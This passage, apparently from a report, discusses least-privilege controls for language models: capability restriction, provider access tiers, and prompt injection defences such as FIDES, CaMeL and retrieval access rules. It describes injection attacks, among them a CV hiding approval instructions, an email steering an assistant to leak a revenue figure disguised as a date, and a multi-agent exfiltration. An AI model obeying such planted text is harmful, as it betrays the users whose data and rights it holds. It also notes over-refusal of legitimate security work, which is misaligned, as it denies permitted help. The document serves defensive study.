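The theorem can cover several tasks if one treats their answers as a single label. Suppose a representation supports ten independent yes-or-no tasks, each balanced and each predicted with 90% accuracy. Its utility is 10 × 0.85, or about 8.5 bits. If every combination of answers is possible for every input, some attribute must be at least 1.8¹⁰ (about 357) times easier to guess from the representation than from the ten labels alone. The guaranteed leakage therefore grows with the number of tasks.

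A general-purpose model has no fixed *Y*, so applying this result to one requires inference beyond the theorem. Gender is an unrelated attribute when the task is to detect smiles, but a language model needs it to correct the pronouns in a letter. Almost any attribute might be relevant to some request, so developers cannot say in advance what the representation should leave out, or separate fundamental leakage from the rest until a request arrives. A representation useful for nearly any question probably has to keep nearly everything about the input, but Stadler and colleagues do not prove this.

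Separate evidence about language models supports that inference. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts almost never produce the same final hidden state. Hidden states are the representations a model computes for each token. The proof covers models built from smooth functions, with random starting weights and ordinary training, but not models whose numbers have been rounded to save space. The researchers also found no matches in billions of comparisons across six models.

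They also wrote a program that recovers the prompt from the states at one layer. It tries each token in the vocabulary until one reproduces the first state, then keeps that token and moves on to the second state. For a prompt of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, this takes at most 5 million trials, compared with 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible prompts. The program needs the state at every position. In theory the last state alone identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from that state to future work.

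The proof shows that the states differ but not by how much, so a developer can still make them harder to tell apart. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (2026) does this by compressing the states into a smaller set of numbers. Reducing the set from 1,024 numbers to 256 made prompts harder to recover but also made the model worse at predicting text. The same conflict between utility and leakage therefore appears in language models, though the experiment measures prompt recovery, not the leakage in Theorem 2.

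Personal details can also be easy to read from a model's hidden states. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) reports that linear classifiers could identify users' demographic groups from several models' hidden states with 100% accuracy by the middle layers. Some users stated their group outright in their introductions, so the result shows that the models retain such details but doesn't show that they can always infer them.

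An organisation that saves hidden states, for example to speed up long conversations, should give them the same access control list as the text they came from. It should do the same when it runs the first layers of a model on its own machines and sends the states to an outside provider.

The theorem does not limit the separation of training data in this way, because it concerns what a representation reveals about an input. Non-interference concerns how restricted training records affect an answer, so a modular model can meet it even if the model's hidden states reveal every word of the user's question.

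Rauba and colleagues want to restrict the computation each request can reach, and they cite the theorem as a possible limit on their approach. The theorem applies only indirectly, because their approach restricts what a model can do for a user, while Stadler and colleagues measure what an observer can learn about the user's input.

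## Limiting which abilities each user can reach

Providers usually run everyone's requests through the same weights, because a separate model for each customer would need far more hardware. At least in principle, a pupil who wants help with chemistry homework can therefore reach the same model abilities as a user who specializes in nerve agents.

Training a model to refuse, or filtering its answers, makes forbidden answers rarer but leaves the ability in the weights. If a forbidden answer appears 0.1% of the time, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting it at least once, unless the provider notices and closes the account first.

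Permissions over company documents don't help much in limiting which abilities each user can reach, since a model can learn to write attack software from public pages. To restrict such an ability, a developer can change the model's training, its internal computation, or the checks around it.

| Where the developer sets the limit | Can approved users keep the ability? | What someone who copies the weights gets |
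|---|---|---|
| Training data, by removing a subject | Only if the developer trains another model | A model that never studied the subject |
| Training method, by confining a subject to removable weights | Yes, in the complete version | The ability, if the copy is complete |
| Computation inside the model | Yes, at a higher setting | Everything, because the thief chooses the setting |
| Checks around the model | Yes, with looser checks | Everything, without the checks |

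### Leaving a subject out of the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed text about biological threats from a training set and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. It used a list of suspicious terms to find candidate documents and a trained classifier to check them. On unrelated tests, the resulting models did as well as models trained on unfiltered data.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times what existing safeguards added after training could withstand. At about three-quarters of a word per token, that is roughly 2,250 books of 100,000 words each, which would deter an amateur but probably not a state.

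Filtering protects less well when a model can look things up. The filtered models lacked the dangerous information themselves but could still use it when it appeared in their input, for example from a search tool.

Filtering also takes the ability away from people with good reasons to use it. A vaccine researcher gets the same filtered model as everyone else, and the developer can help her only by paying to train another one. The loss would be worse in cybersecurity, because the knowledge needed to repair a flaw overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to exploit it.

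### Confining a subject to removable weights

*Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a way to get a complete model and a restricted one from a single training run. The developer reserves some weights for a subject. When the training program reaches text on that subject, it updates only those weights, so most of what the model learns about the subject is stored there. Deleting them afterwards should remove the model's knowledge of the subject and leave the rest of the model intact.

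In one experiment on a model with 0.7 billion weights, researchers assigned 20 virology tokens, including "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", to 80 units in each of the first eight layers. They then deleted those units and retrained the model on virology text to see whether the knowledge would return. The model's loss (its prediction error) was still 0.182 higher on a set of biology texts and 0.032 higher on general educational text. This means it typically gave the correct next token about 17% less probability on the biology texts and 3% less on the general text.

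Shifting a model's performance on a whole subject with 20 tokens is impressive, since nobody could label every dangerous sentence. But a model that gives the right words 17% lower probability may still answer many questions about viruses.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tests a stricter version, in which text on the chosen subject can update only the reserved weights. It uses this method to remove biology from a small model trained on English Wikipedia. When some articles were mislabeled, the model lost less general knowledge with this method than with filtering, for the same reduction in biology. Restoring the biology took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as for a model that had "unlearned" the subject after training. The 2024 method did only about as well as a weak filter and needed more computation.

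A provider could run the complete version of the model for approved biologists and the reduced version for everyone else. However, the provider would have to decide before training which subjects to restrict, and the published tests used models far smaller than the ones people worry about.

### Choosing how much of the model each request can use

Rauba and colleagues would instead set the limit when a request arrives. Their least-privilege language model has three parts:

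1. The monitor gathers signals about the request, such as its wording or the user's role.
2. The allocator turns those signals into a privilege level, *g*.
3. The enforcer restricts the model's weights to that level while it answers.

The stored weights don't change, so the next request can run at a different level. The allocator is meant to keep the average *g* as low as possible while the model's average score stays above a target the provider chooses.

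The enforcer works on the tables of weights inside the model. It replaces a table *W* with the product of two others, *B* and *A*. (LoRA adapters use a similar product but add it to *W*.) If *b*ᵢ is column *i* of *B* and *a*ᵢ is row *i* of *A*, the table at level *g* is:

*W*(*g*) = *b*₁*a*₁ + *b*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*_g*a*_g

Each product *b*ᵢ*a*ᵢ is a factor, and the enforcer keeps the first *g* of them. At level 1, the table can output only multiples of the list *b*₁. At level 2, it can output any mixture of *b*₁ and *b*₂. The number of independent directions is the table's rank, which is at most *g*. Raising *g* adds directions without taking any away, so any computation possible at one level remains possible at every higher level. Rauba and colleagues define privilege as reachable computation, meaning the computations possible at a given level.

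### Training the model to work at every level

Cutting factors out of an ordinary model ruins it, because its training assumed that all of them would be present. Rauba and colleagues therefore fine-tune the factors. They start by splitting each chosen table with singular value decomposition, a standard method that puts the factors with the largest effect first. For every batch of text, the training program runs the model at full rank, *r*, and again at a lower rank, *g*, picked at random. It then adjusts the factors to reduce a combined loss:

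total = *e*^(−*s*ᵣ) × *L*(*r*) + *s*ᵣ + *e*^(−*s*_g) × *L*(*g*) + *s*_g

Here *L* is the loss at each rank, and *s* is a number learned separately for each rank. The larger *s* is, the less that rank counts. Without the added *s* terms, training could shrink the total by making every *s* very large, and the model would learn nothing.

Training uses the first factors in nearly every run and the last ones mostly in full-rank runs, so the most widely useful computation moves into the first factors. After this training, lowering the rank only slightly reduced the models' ability to predict ordinary text until the rank was very low.

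### Results for Pythia-1B and Qwen2.5-0.5B

Rauba and colleagues tested small models on three puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust. The models had to judge whether a string of brackets was balanced, whether one string was longer than another, and whether a string contained a shorter one. As the rank fell, accuracy dropped first on the harder puzzles.

They also compared rules for choosing the rank. One rule picks a single rank that met the accuracy target in earlier tests and uses it for every puzzle. A stepwise rule starts at the lowest rank and moves up while the model is uncertain, measured as 1 minus the probability of its most likely answer. The table gives accuracy and average rank, each averaged over accuracy targets of 80%, 90% and 95%.

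| Model and puzzle | Full rank | Lowest rank | Single rank | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, brackets | 99% at 2,048 | 87% at 128 | 91% at 469 | 90% at 240 |
| Pythia-1B, length | 99% at 2,048 | 96% at 128 | 96% at 128 | 96% at 128 |
| Pythia-1B, substring | 100% at 2,048 | 76% at 128 | 92% at 597 | 89% at 291 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, brackets | 99% at 896 | 92% at 56 | 93% at 75 | 94% at 73 |
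| Qwen2.5-0.5B, length | 99% at 896 | 71% at 56 | 92% at 485 | 90% at 223 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, substring | 100% at 896 | 78% at 56 | 93% at 299 | 90% at 178 |

In four of the six rows, the stepwise rule used 40% to 54% less rank than the single-rank rule. It was also one to three percentage points less accurate in those rows, so some of the saving came from allowing more mistakes. The stepwise rule must also run the model again each time it moves up a rank, which takes extra time.

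The average rank can also be low while some requests still have broad access. Suppose 80% of requests run at rank 100 and 20% at rank 700. The average is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 700 = 220, which is 69% lower than running everything at 700. But an attacker only has to get a request into the 20% that still run at 700.

The stepwise rule may even help him do it, because it grants more privilege to harder requests, and a question about making a weapon is likely to be hard. Rauba and colleagues used only the prompt as a signal in these tests, so the rule would give a cleared chemist and a stranger the same privilege if they typed the same words. They expect other signals, such as information about the user, to improve the choice.

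### Why a lower rank does not forbid a subject

Rank measures how much computation is available, not what the computation is about, so a low rank may block a harmless proof while still allowing the model to produce a dangerous fact. In the same puzzle tests, a third model, Llama 3.2 1B, still scored at least 96% on every puzzle at 6% of its full rank, even though it had lost nearly all its privilege by the paper's measure.

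Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that no particular rank corresponds to a particular ability. To suppress a subject, they looked for tables whose rank mattered more to that subject than to others. They lowered the rank of one table at a time in Qwen2.5-0.5B and measured the model's scores on exam questions in biology, chemistry, physics, mathematics and computer science. Most changes had little effect, but a few lowered scores in some subjects much more than in others.

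A search program then combined up to nine of these changes. It favoured combinations with low scores in the unwanted subjects and high scores in the rest, and heavily penalised any that lowered the score of a subject worth keeping by more than one percentage point. Rauba and colleagues report that the method could suppress chemistry alone, or chemistry and biology together, without harming the other subjects. That is encouraging, but physics and computer science are easy to preserve while suppressing chemistry or biology. A harder test would be to suppress the chemistry of nerve agents while keeping the chemistry of pesticides.

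They also tested whether a low rank removes an ability or only hides it. They told Pythia-1B to write a poem about the moon instead of answering the bracket puzzles, then trained a linear classifier to find the right answer in the model's last layer. At ranks of 512 and above, the classifier found the answer almost as often as the model normally gave it, so the instruction had only hidden the answer. At ranks of 64 and below, the classifier did little better than chance, which suggests that the low rank prevented the model from working out the answer. This is good evidence but not proof, because a linear classifier can miss information, as the LEACE experiments showed.

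Rauba and colleagues are inconsistent about how well the limit would survive an attack. They first claim that repeated questioning cannot recover a suppressed ability unless the allocator raises the level, but elsewhere say that clever prompts or fine-tuning might recover it. The more cautious claim is safer to rely on, because the experiments did not test attempts to get around the limit. They also say that such an interface is not a safety solution in itself.

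Even with a perfect enforcer, the allocator would still have to make the hardest decision. For example, it would have to judge whether a request for a toxin's structure came from a poisons unit or from someone planning to poison people, and a mistake would grant too much privilege or too little.

### One Anthropic model under two sets of safeguards

Commercial providers put limits around the model. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, alongside a restricted model called Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company had decided less than three months earlier that no existing safeguards were good enough for a general release of a model this capable.

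Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, share one underlying model. Fable has stricter classifiers, which block high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research. An older model usually answers the blocked requests, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes these substitutes as less capable.

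Substituting an older model is a firmer limit than an instruction to refuse, because the older model can't use abilities it doesn't have. But the substitution happens only when the classifier recognises the request, so the full model still answers requests that an attacker has disguised well enough.

Anthropic also lets some customers use the results of an ability without controlling it. Claude Enterprise customers outside its verification scheme can use a product called Claude Security to have Mythos 5.2 scan their code for flaws. This is close to least privilege in its original sense, because a company that wants its own code checked does not need to ask the model for anything else.

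### Who qualifies for Anthropic's tiers

Anthropic loosens its cybersecurity safeguards for customers who pass its checks. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers as of 2 December. In the table, a penetration test is a simulated attack that the system's owner has authorised.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it covers | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Penetration tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
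| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| What applicants must show | Identity and a description of their security work | A record of testing, such as an accreditation | Authority to test such systems, and work that Red Team Access blocks |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Individuals need a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. The two upper tiers also require background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outbound network traffic, but organisations only attest that they have these controls. Anthropic keeps records of approved customers' use by default so that it can look for misuse. Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and several other activities are forbidden at every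 tier.

Anthropic tells customers to treat each grant "like any other privileged access". It advises them to reserve Specialized Access for the small group whose work is still blocked at the tier below, and to give most employees no grant at all. On its Team plans, however, Defense Access applies to every user, and the administrator cannot limit it to some of them. A 40-person company with two security staff would give 38 people access they don't need.

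The scheme originally had one level, which covered some Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company introduced the three tiers, added Mythos 5.1, and began moving the organisations that already had early access to Mythos into the top tier. It has since added Mythos 5.2. From 15 December, Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived API keys and will require phishing-resistant login.

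### OpenAI's restrictions on cyber abilities

OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 1 September 2026) reported that the company planned to release the model broadly but let only a limited group of testers use its full power.

OpenAI introduced the checks behind such access in February, when it launched Trusted Access for Cyber. Individuals verify their identity online, and companies apply through an OpenAI representative. In April, OpenAI gave the highest tiers a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned to refuse fewer legitimate security requests, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026). OpenAI thus trains separate cybersecurity models for approved users, whereas Anthropic uses one model with different classifiers.

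Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains that the identity check includes a government ID and other signals, such as the state of the applicant's device. Since 1 September, individual members have also had to log in with a passkey stored on a physical device, or return to ordinary access. The secure login is needed because an ID check establishes who opened an account, but not whether the same person is still using it.

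In August, OpenAI divided Daybreak, its programme for security teams, into a Blue tier for defence and a Red tier for authorised attacks. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, initially only to some Red customers. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports the company's claim that the new model beats Astra on most cybersecurity tasks, even when Astra doesn't refuse. With the release, OpenAI added identity requirements and began monitoring risky requests more closely.

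### What tiers add to a classifier

A hospital's penetration tester and an extortionist may send the same request for a program that exploits a flaw, and a classifier that sees only the text can't distinguish them. An identity check and evidence of past work give the provider information that the prompt doesn't contain, and an account it can trace and close.

Withholding the ability from everyone would also hurt defenders. In Anthropic's test on 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. At the same rates, Mythos 5.2 would find about 150 more flaws in a similar number of unknown ones, which a defender could repair or an attacker could use. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says that building safeguards both strong and precise enough for a field with so many good and bad uses is a major challenge. Until someone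 builds them, tiers are the most practical way to give the ability to some people and not others.

### Misjudged requests and unfair exclusions

Classifiers inconvenience many honest users because attackers are rare. Suppose a provider receives 1 million cybersecurity requests, of which 1,000 come from attackers. A classifier that catches 95% of the attackers' requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others would block 950 requests from attackers and 9,990 legitimate ones.

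Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, and says the safeguards are just as robust. The count covers all blocks, so it doesn't show how much of the drop came from fewer mistaken blocks. Verification also leads to errors. In an earlier version of its rules, Anthropic said it expected to turn down some eligible applicants and to keep blocking some legitimate work by approved users.

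The entry requirements favour established companies. A small testing firm without an accreditation or similar proof must be at least a year old, employ two certified testers and supply evidence of recent work. Freelance penetration testers can't apply for Red Team Access as individuals. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, told CNN in April that such tools should not be only for the "biggest fanciest companies". *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* (Gold, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's wider access with Anthropic's decision at the time to limit Mythos to a tightly controlled group.

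Some security researchers make a similar complaint about OpenAI's tiers. They say the limits on Daybreak Blue put defenders at a disadvantage, because attackers can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. The complaint is strongest where open-weight models are nearly as good as the restricted ones. If the restricted model is much better, keeping it from attackers is worth some inconvenience to defenders.

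### Who controls the tiers

Baker also said that OpenAI should not be the only judge of who gets access to its tools. Involving a government shares that decision but makes access depend on the government too. For example, Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government, even though applicants may be defending another country's power grid.

An organisation that depends on a restricted model for its defences can lose them without breaking any rule. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after a US export order shut down some versions of Mythos in June 2026, Cisco and the industrial-security company Dragos kept their preview access, but the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its own.

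Providers can also decide which outsiders examine their models. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had left the UK AI Security Institute out of its pre-release tests for the first time. The institute did test the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release in November.

Rauba and colleagues warn that limits inside a model could enable opaque censorship or discriminatory access. Limits outside the model carry the same risk. Publishing the criteria for access, as Anthropic does, at least lets outsiders challenge them. Rejected applicants may apply again after seven days, but Anthropic also judges the new application.

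## Enforcing permissions when a model accepts any input

An identity check can establish who sent a request, but not who wrote the text inside it. When a verified employee asks an assistant to summarise an email from a stranger, the stranger's words reach the model too. Conventional programs block such text by rejecting every input that isn't on a list of allowed inputs. A general-purpose model can't do this, because people value it for handling inputs that nobody listed in advance.

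### Listed and unlisted inputs

A date-of-birth field on a web form might accept only real dates from 1900 to 2026 and show an error message for anything else, such as a name or a command. There are 46,386 valid dates, so a tester could try every one.

An assistant that summarises email has to accept complaints, contracts, poems and messages in languages its developers can't read. The developers can limit an email's length and file type, but if they also limited its topic and wording, the assistant would fail on unusual emails.

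The principles from 1975 therefore apply unevenly. Least privilege still applies to the model as an identity, because an organisation can decide which files it may open and which tools it may use. The other three principles work only in the system around the model:

- **Fail-safe defaults.** A program can refuse any tool call that isn't on a list, but it can't do the same for sentences.
- **Complete mediation.** A program can check each request to open a file or send a message. It can't check how one sentence in the input affects the model's next word, because that happens inside the calculation.
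- **Separation of privilege.** A person or a separate program can approve an action. A second copy of the same model is a poor approver, since the text that misled the first copy may mislead the second.

### Instructions and data in one stream

In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in text that a model will process, and the model follows them. David C compares this with SQL injection, an older attack on databases, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which published the article in December 2025.

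Programs send commands to databases in a language called SQL. If an online shop builds a command by pasting in whatever a customer typed as a surname, a customer who types SQL instead can make the database run it. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command and the surname separately, so the database never treats the surname as a command. These attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites.

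Language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query. The application joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents into one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts the next token from all of them. In David C's example, a recruiter's system uses a model to score CVs, and an applicant hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it. Developers can mark where the CV begins and ends, but the marks are also tokens, and nothing forces the model to treat the text between them as data.

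Developers can also train a model to prioritise their instructions, or scan documents for known attacks. These defences make attacks harder without ruling them out. A scanner that blocks particular phrases fails because an attacker can always reword the instruction. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which attacks defeated a combination of two defences with a 100% success rate, and 12 other defences about as easily.

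David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", like the agent described earlier that used its own rights to delete firewall logs for an unprivileged user. Engineers can usually fix this fault in a conventional program, but for a language model, David C advises designers to assume that an attacker could use any tool the model can. If an organisation can't tolerate that risk, it may need to do the job without a language model.

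### The rights of the requester and the author

One control outside the model, described earlier, is to run each request with only *A* ∩ *U*, the rights that the agent and the user share. But if Alice's assistant, acting on her behalf, reads an email from a stranger, the stranger can still exploit her rights, because she has full access to her own mailbox.

David C recommends a stricter rule, which came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes someone's text, it keeps only the rights that person also has. If *W* is the set of the author's rights, the request runs with *A* ∩ *U* ∩ *W*. Suppose an assistant may read Alice's mail, edit her calendar and send messages. Once it opens an email from a stranger, who has none of these rights, it can only show Alice an answer.

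This rule doesn't limit which emails the assistant can summarise, but Alice can no longer have it act on what it reads, such as by accepting an invitation. The loss grows with the number of authors, because in a thread with ten contributors the assistant keeps only the rights that all ten hold.

### Documents that every recipient may read

Many assistants use retrieval, which means fetching documents when someone asks a question and adding them to the model's input. Retrieved documents are easier to control than training data because each is still a separate file with its own access control list (ACL).

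Bhatt and colleagues show why checking only the requester's rights is not enough. In their example, Alice asks an assistant to draft a reply to Bob, and the assistant searches her mailbox for relevant information. Bob has hidden an instruction in his email that makes the assistant look up a confidential revenue figure and disguise it in the reply, for example as a proposed meeting date. The draft looks ordinary to Alice, so she sends it. The assistant never exceeds her rights, because she is allowed to read the figure.

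Under their rule, the assistant may give the model a document only if everyone who will see the answer may read that document. If *P* is the set of those people and *L*(*d*) is the ACL of document *d*, the condition is *P* ⊆ *L*(*d*). This rule extends their principle for fine-tuned models to retrieval. When Alice copies Charlie into a reply, Alice, Charlie and the recipient all need access to *d*. If the answer goes into a shared document, everyone who can open the shared document needs access to *d*.

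The assistant still accepts any email, but it can use fewer documents when its reply goes to more people. Suppose Alice is allowed to read 10,000 documents, Bob is allowed to read 2,000 of them, and Charlie is allowed to read 600 of those 2,000. A reply to Bob can use 2,000 documents, and a reply to both Bob and Charlie can use 600. If Bob works for another company, the number may be close to zero.

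Many good replies depend on documents the recipient can't open. For example, Alice might want to give Bob a delivery date from an internal schedule. Bhatt and colleagues therefore let Alice approve the use of a document when she reviews drafts. An assistant that sends messages without review has to reply without using the document. Alice is more likely to notice that a revenue report is irrelevant to a reply about meetings than to spot a figure disguised as a date.

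The rule protects secrets but doesn't stop Bob's email from making an agent delete files or pay the wrong person.

### Labels that restrict later actions

Labels on data can also restrict those actions. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that attaches two labels to each piece of data an agent handles. One lists the people who may read it, and the other records whether its source is trusted. When the agent combines two pieces, only people on both lists may read the result, and the result is untrusted if either piece was. If Alice, Bob and Charlie may read some meeting notes, and Alice, Charlie and Dana may read a budget, only Alice and Charlie may read a summary of both.

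An ordinary program checks the labels before each tool call. One rule allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if untrusted data did not influence it. Another allows a message only if every recipient may read its contents. These rules resemble those of the Biba and Bell-LaPadula models, applied within a single conversation.

A simple agent would soon be unable to do much, because a single untrusted email in its input makes everything it does afterwards untrusted. FIDES avoids this by hiding the email from the model that chooses the tool calls. Suppose Alice asks the agent to send her manager a summary of her three latest emails:

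1. The planning model requests the emails. The system stores them and gives the model only a name for each stored item.
2. The planning model asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarise the stored emails. The system stores the summary under another name.
3. The planning model tells the email tool to send the stored summary to the manager.

The planning model never reads the emails, so nothing in them can change the recipient or add a step, though they can still make the summary wrong.

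Some tasks require passing information from the emails to the planning model, such as whether one of them proposes a meeting. Restricting the second model's output to yes or no limits an attacker to one bit of influence instead of a page of text. A company may decide to accept that risk.

CaMeL, a 2025 design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, sets an agent's plan before the agent reads any untrusted text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL's planning model turns the user's request into a program. Data that the agent reads later can determine which branch of the program runs, but can't add a new branch. CaMeL also labels each value with where it came from and who may read it, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026).

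Bhatt and colleagues object that CaMeL wouldn't stop Bob, because Alice did ask for a reply and a disguised figure can get past CaMeL's policies. Labels don't depend on wording, so a strict label-based rule about recipients would block any reply based on the revenue report, even if the figure looked like a date. But Kolluri and colleagues use a looser rule, which allows a message if its recipients may read the contents or if nothing untrusted influenced the decision to send it. Under that rule, Alice's request might be enough to release the figure.

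### Which tasks the labels block

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks with planted attacks. On an unprotected agent using GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded. With the checks on, none did, after the researchers excluded cases that the benchmark misjudged or the policies allowed. The table shows how many tasks the agents completed without an attack. The last column gives the share of tasks in which the agent must read something before deciding what to do.

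| Type of task | No protection | Checks alone | FIDES with checks | Next step depends on data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

Adding the checks to an ordinary agent cut its average success rate across the four types from 84% to 42%. FIDES raised it to 50%.

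Some of this loss occurred because GPT-4o confused the names of stored items and sometimes opened untrusted data unnecessarily. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised FIDES's score on travel from 41% to 68%. Across all tasks, FIDES with o1 scored 16 percentage points higher than an ordinary agent under the same checks.

A stronger model can't complete the tasks that the policy is meant to block. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Opening the file makes the agent's input untrusted, so the checks block the transaction. A genuine bill and a forged one get the same label, because in both cases someone else's text determines what happens to the user's money. The policy therefore removes a large part of what people want from a general-purpose agent, the ability to read something new and deal with it.

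CaMeL has a similar drawback. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves its success rate on the banking tasks. *ToolFence* (2026) also found in tests that CaMeL ran much more slowly than simpler defences.

### Counting human approvals

Kolluri and colleagues argue that these comparisons overstate the drawbacks of protection. The unprotected agent in such tests can make any payment without asking, while real products often require a person to approve each consequential action. If the unprotected agent has to follow that practice, it is fairer to compare how many tasks each agent can finish without approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the unprotected agent finished 24.3% of tasks without approval and FIDES finished 50.1%.

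Their own system, Prudentia, finished 59.1%. It builds on FIDES by telling the planning model about the labels and rules, so it can look for a permitted way to do the task. Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a document, which means declaring it trusted. If an email contains ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about 19 approvals across the benchmark, against 37 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

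Endorsement works only if the user can judge the document. Alice couldn't see the instruction hidden in Bob's email, so she might have endorsed the email, and the agent would then have trusted it. The tests assumed that people would approve legitimate actions and stop harmful ones. In practice, people who receive frequent requests may start approving them without reading them.

Labels interfere much less with an agent's work when it doesn't need to read untrusted text to choose its actions. Kolluri and colleagues also ran 84 tests on imitation GitLab and Reddit sites. Attacks diverted the unprotected agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of tests, depending on the model and site. No attack diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the unprotected agent. But the agents only had to upvote a post or add a comment, which they could do without reading anything other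 users had written.

### Where labels fail

Data can lose its labels when one agent passes it to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinator asked one agent for job applicants' details and told the other, a messaging agent, to send a summary to a colleague. The database contained a planted instruction. The coordinator's planning model never read it, but its program pasted the summary into the request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and also emailed the details to an outsider.

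The new method sends the trusted instruction and the untrusted data separately, much like a parameterised query. In the benchmark tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separately protected agents and 0.0% with the new method. The new method reduced the number of tasks completed, but only modestly for the strongest models. The 0.2% figure is an average over the benchmark's attacks, so it is weak evidence of how often an attacker who knows of this weakness and targets it would succeed.

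Garby and colleagues found a subtler leak in CaMeL. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when a step that depends on a secret changes the variable, but not when the step leaves it unchanged. An unchanged variable can also reveal the secret, such as whether a bank balance is above a certain amount.

One group of researchers wrote a programming language for agents in which every value carries a label, with machine-checked proofs that the labels meet a form of non-interference. Their agent withstood all but two of 1,296 attacks. Its checks were always on, yet it matched CaMeL's success on the banking tasks with CaMeL's checks off. This suggests that some of the success CaMeL loses when its checks are on is due to its design rather than to labels in general, though the test covered only banking.

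FIDES is designed to give a weaker guarantee than non-interference, so someone who can see which tools an agent calls may be able to infer a secret from its choices. Costa and colleagues decided that preventing this would be too restrictive, because the agent could do almost nothing publicly visible after reading a secret.

All these systems also need correct labels. In the FIDES tests, Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks targeted it. A real company doesn't know where attackers will put their instructions. Marking too little data as untrusted will let some attacks through, and marking too much will make the agent complete fewer tasks than the table shows.

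### Sending a transcript instead of a voice

An organisation can also give the model less input. *The Model Hears You* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should apply least privilege to speech. Early voice assistants converted speech to text and gave the model only the transcript. Many newer models process the sound directly, so they can use tone and accent but can also pick up clues to a speaker's age, sex and identity.

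He et al. tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to refuse to identify people by voice. They used recordings of 12 public figures and removed clips whose words alone identified the speaker. The model answered most of the time. Its accuracy ranged from 11.5% for the poet Ocean Vuong to 100% for Donald Trump.

In another test, 43 artificial voices spoke the same sentence about being a great construction worker. The model recommended promotion for 13 of the 20 male voices and 8 of the 23 female ones. Some of that gap could be chance, and other versions of the test showed less bias or none. If the model had received transcripts instead of audio, all 43 inputs would have been identical, so the voice could not have affected its decision.

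Withholding a speaker's voice from a model was more reliable than telling the model to ignore it. He et al. told a model to refuse to judge emotions in a workplace, then had a user press it to do so anyway. The model refused for only 43.1% of 174 recordings, but it refused every time when it had only the transcript.

He and colleagues argue that users can easily get around refusals, even if training models to refuse might be simpler. They also argue that speech is easier than an image to separate into what a task needs and what it doesn't, although images can reveal personal details too. They suggest disguising the speaker's voice while keeping the sounds a task requires, but leave the effect on these models to future research.

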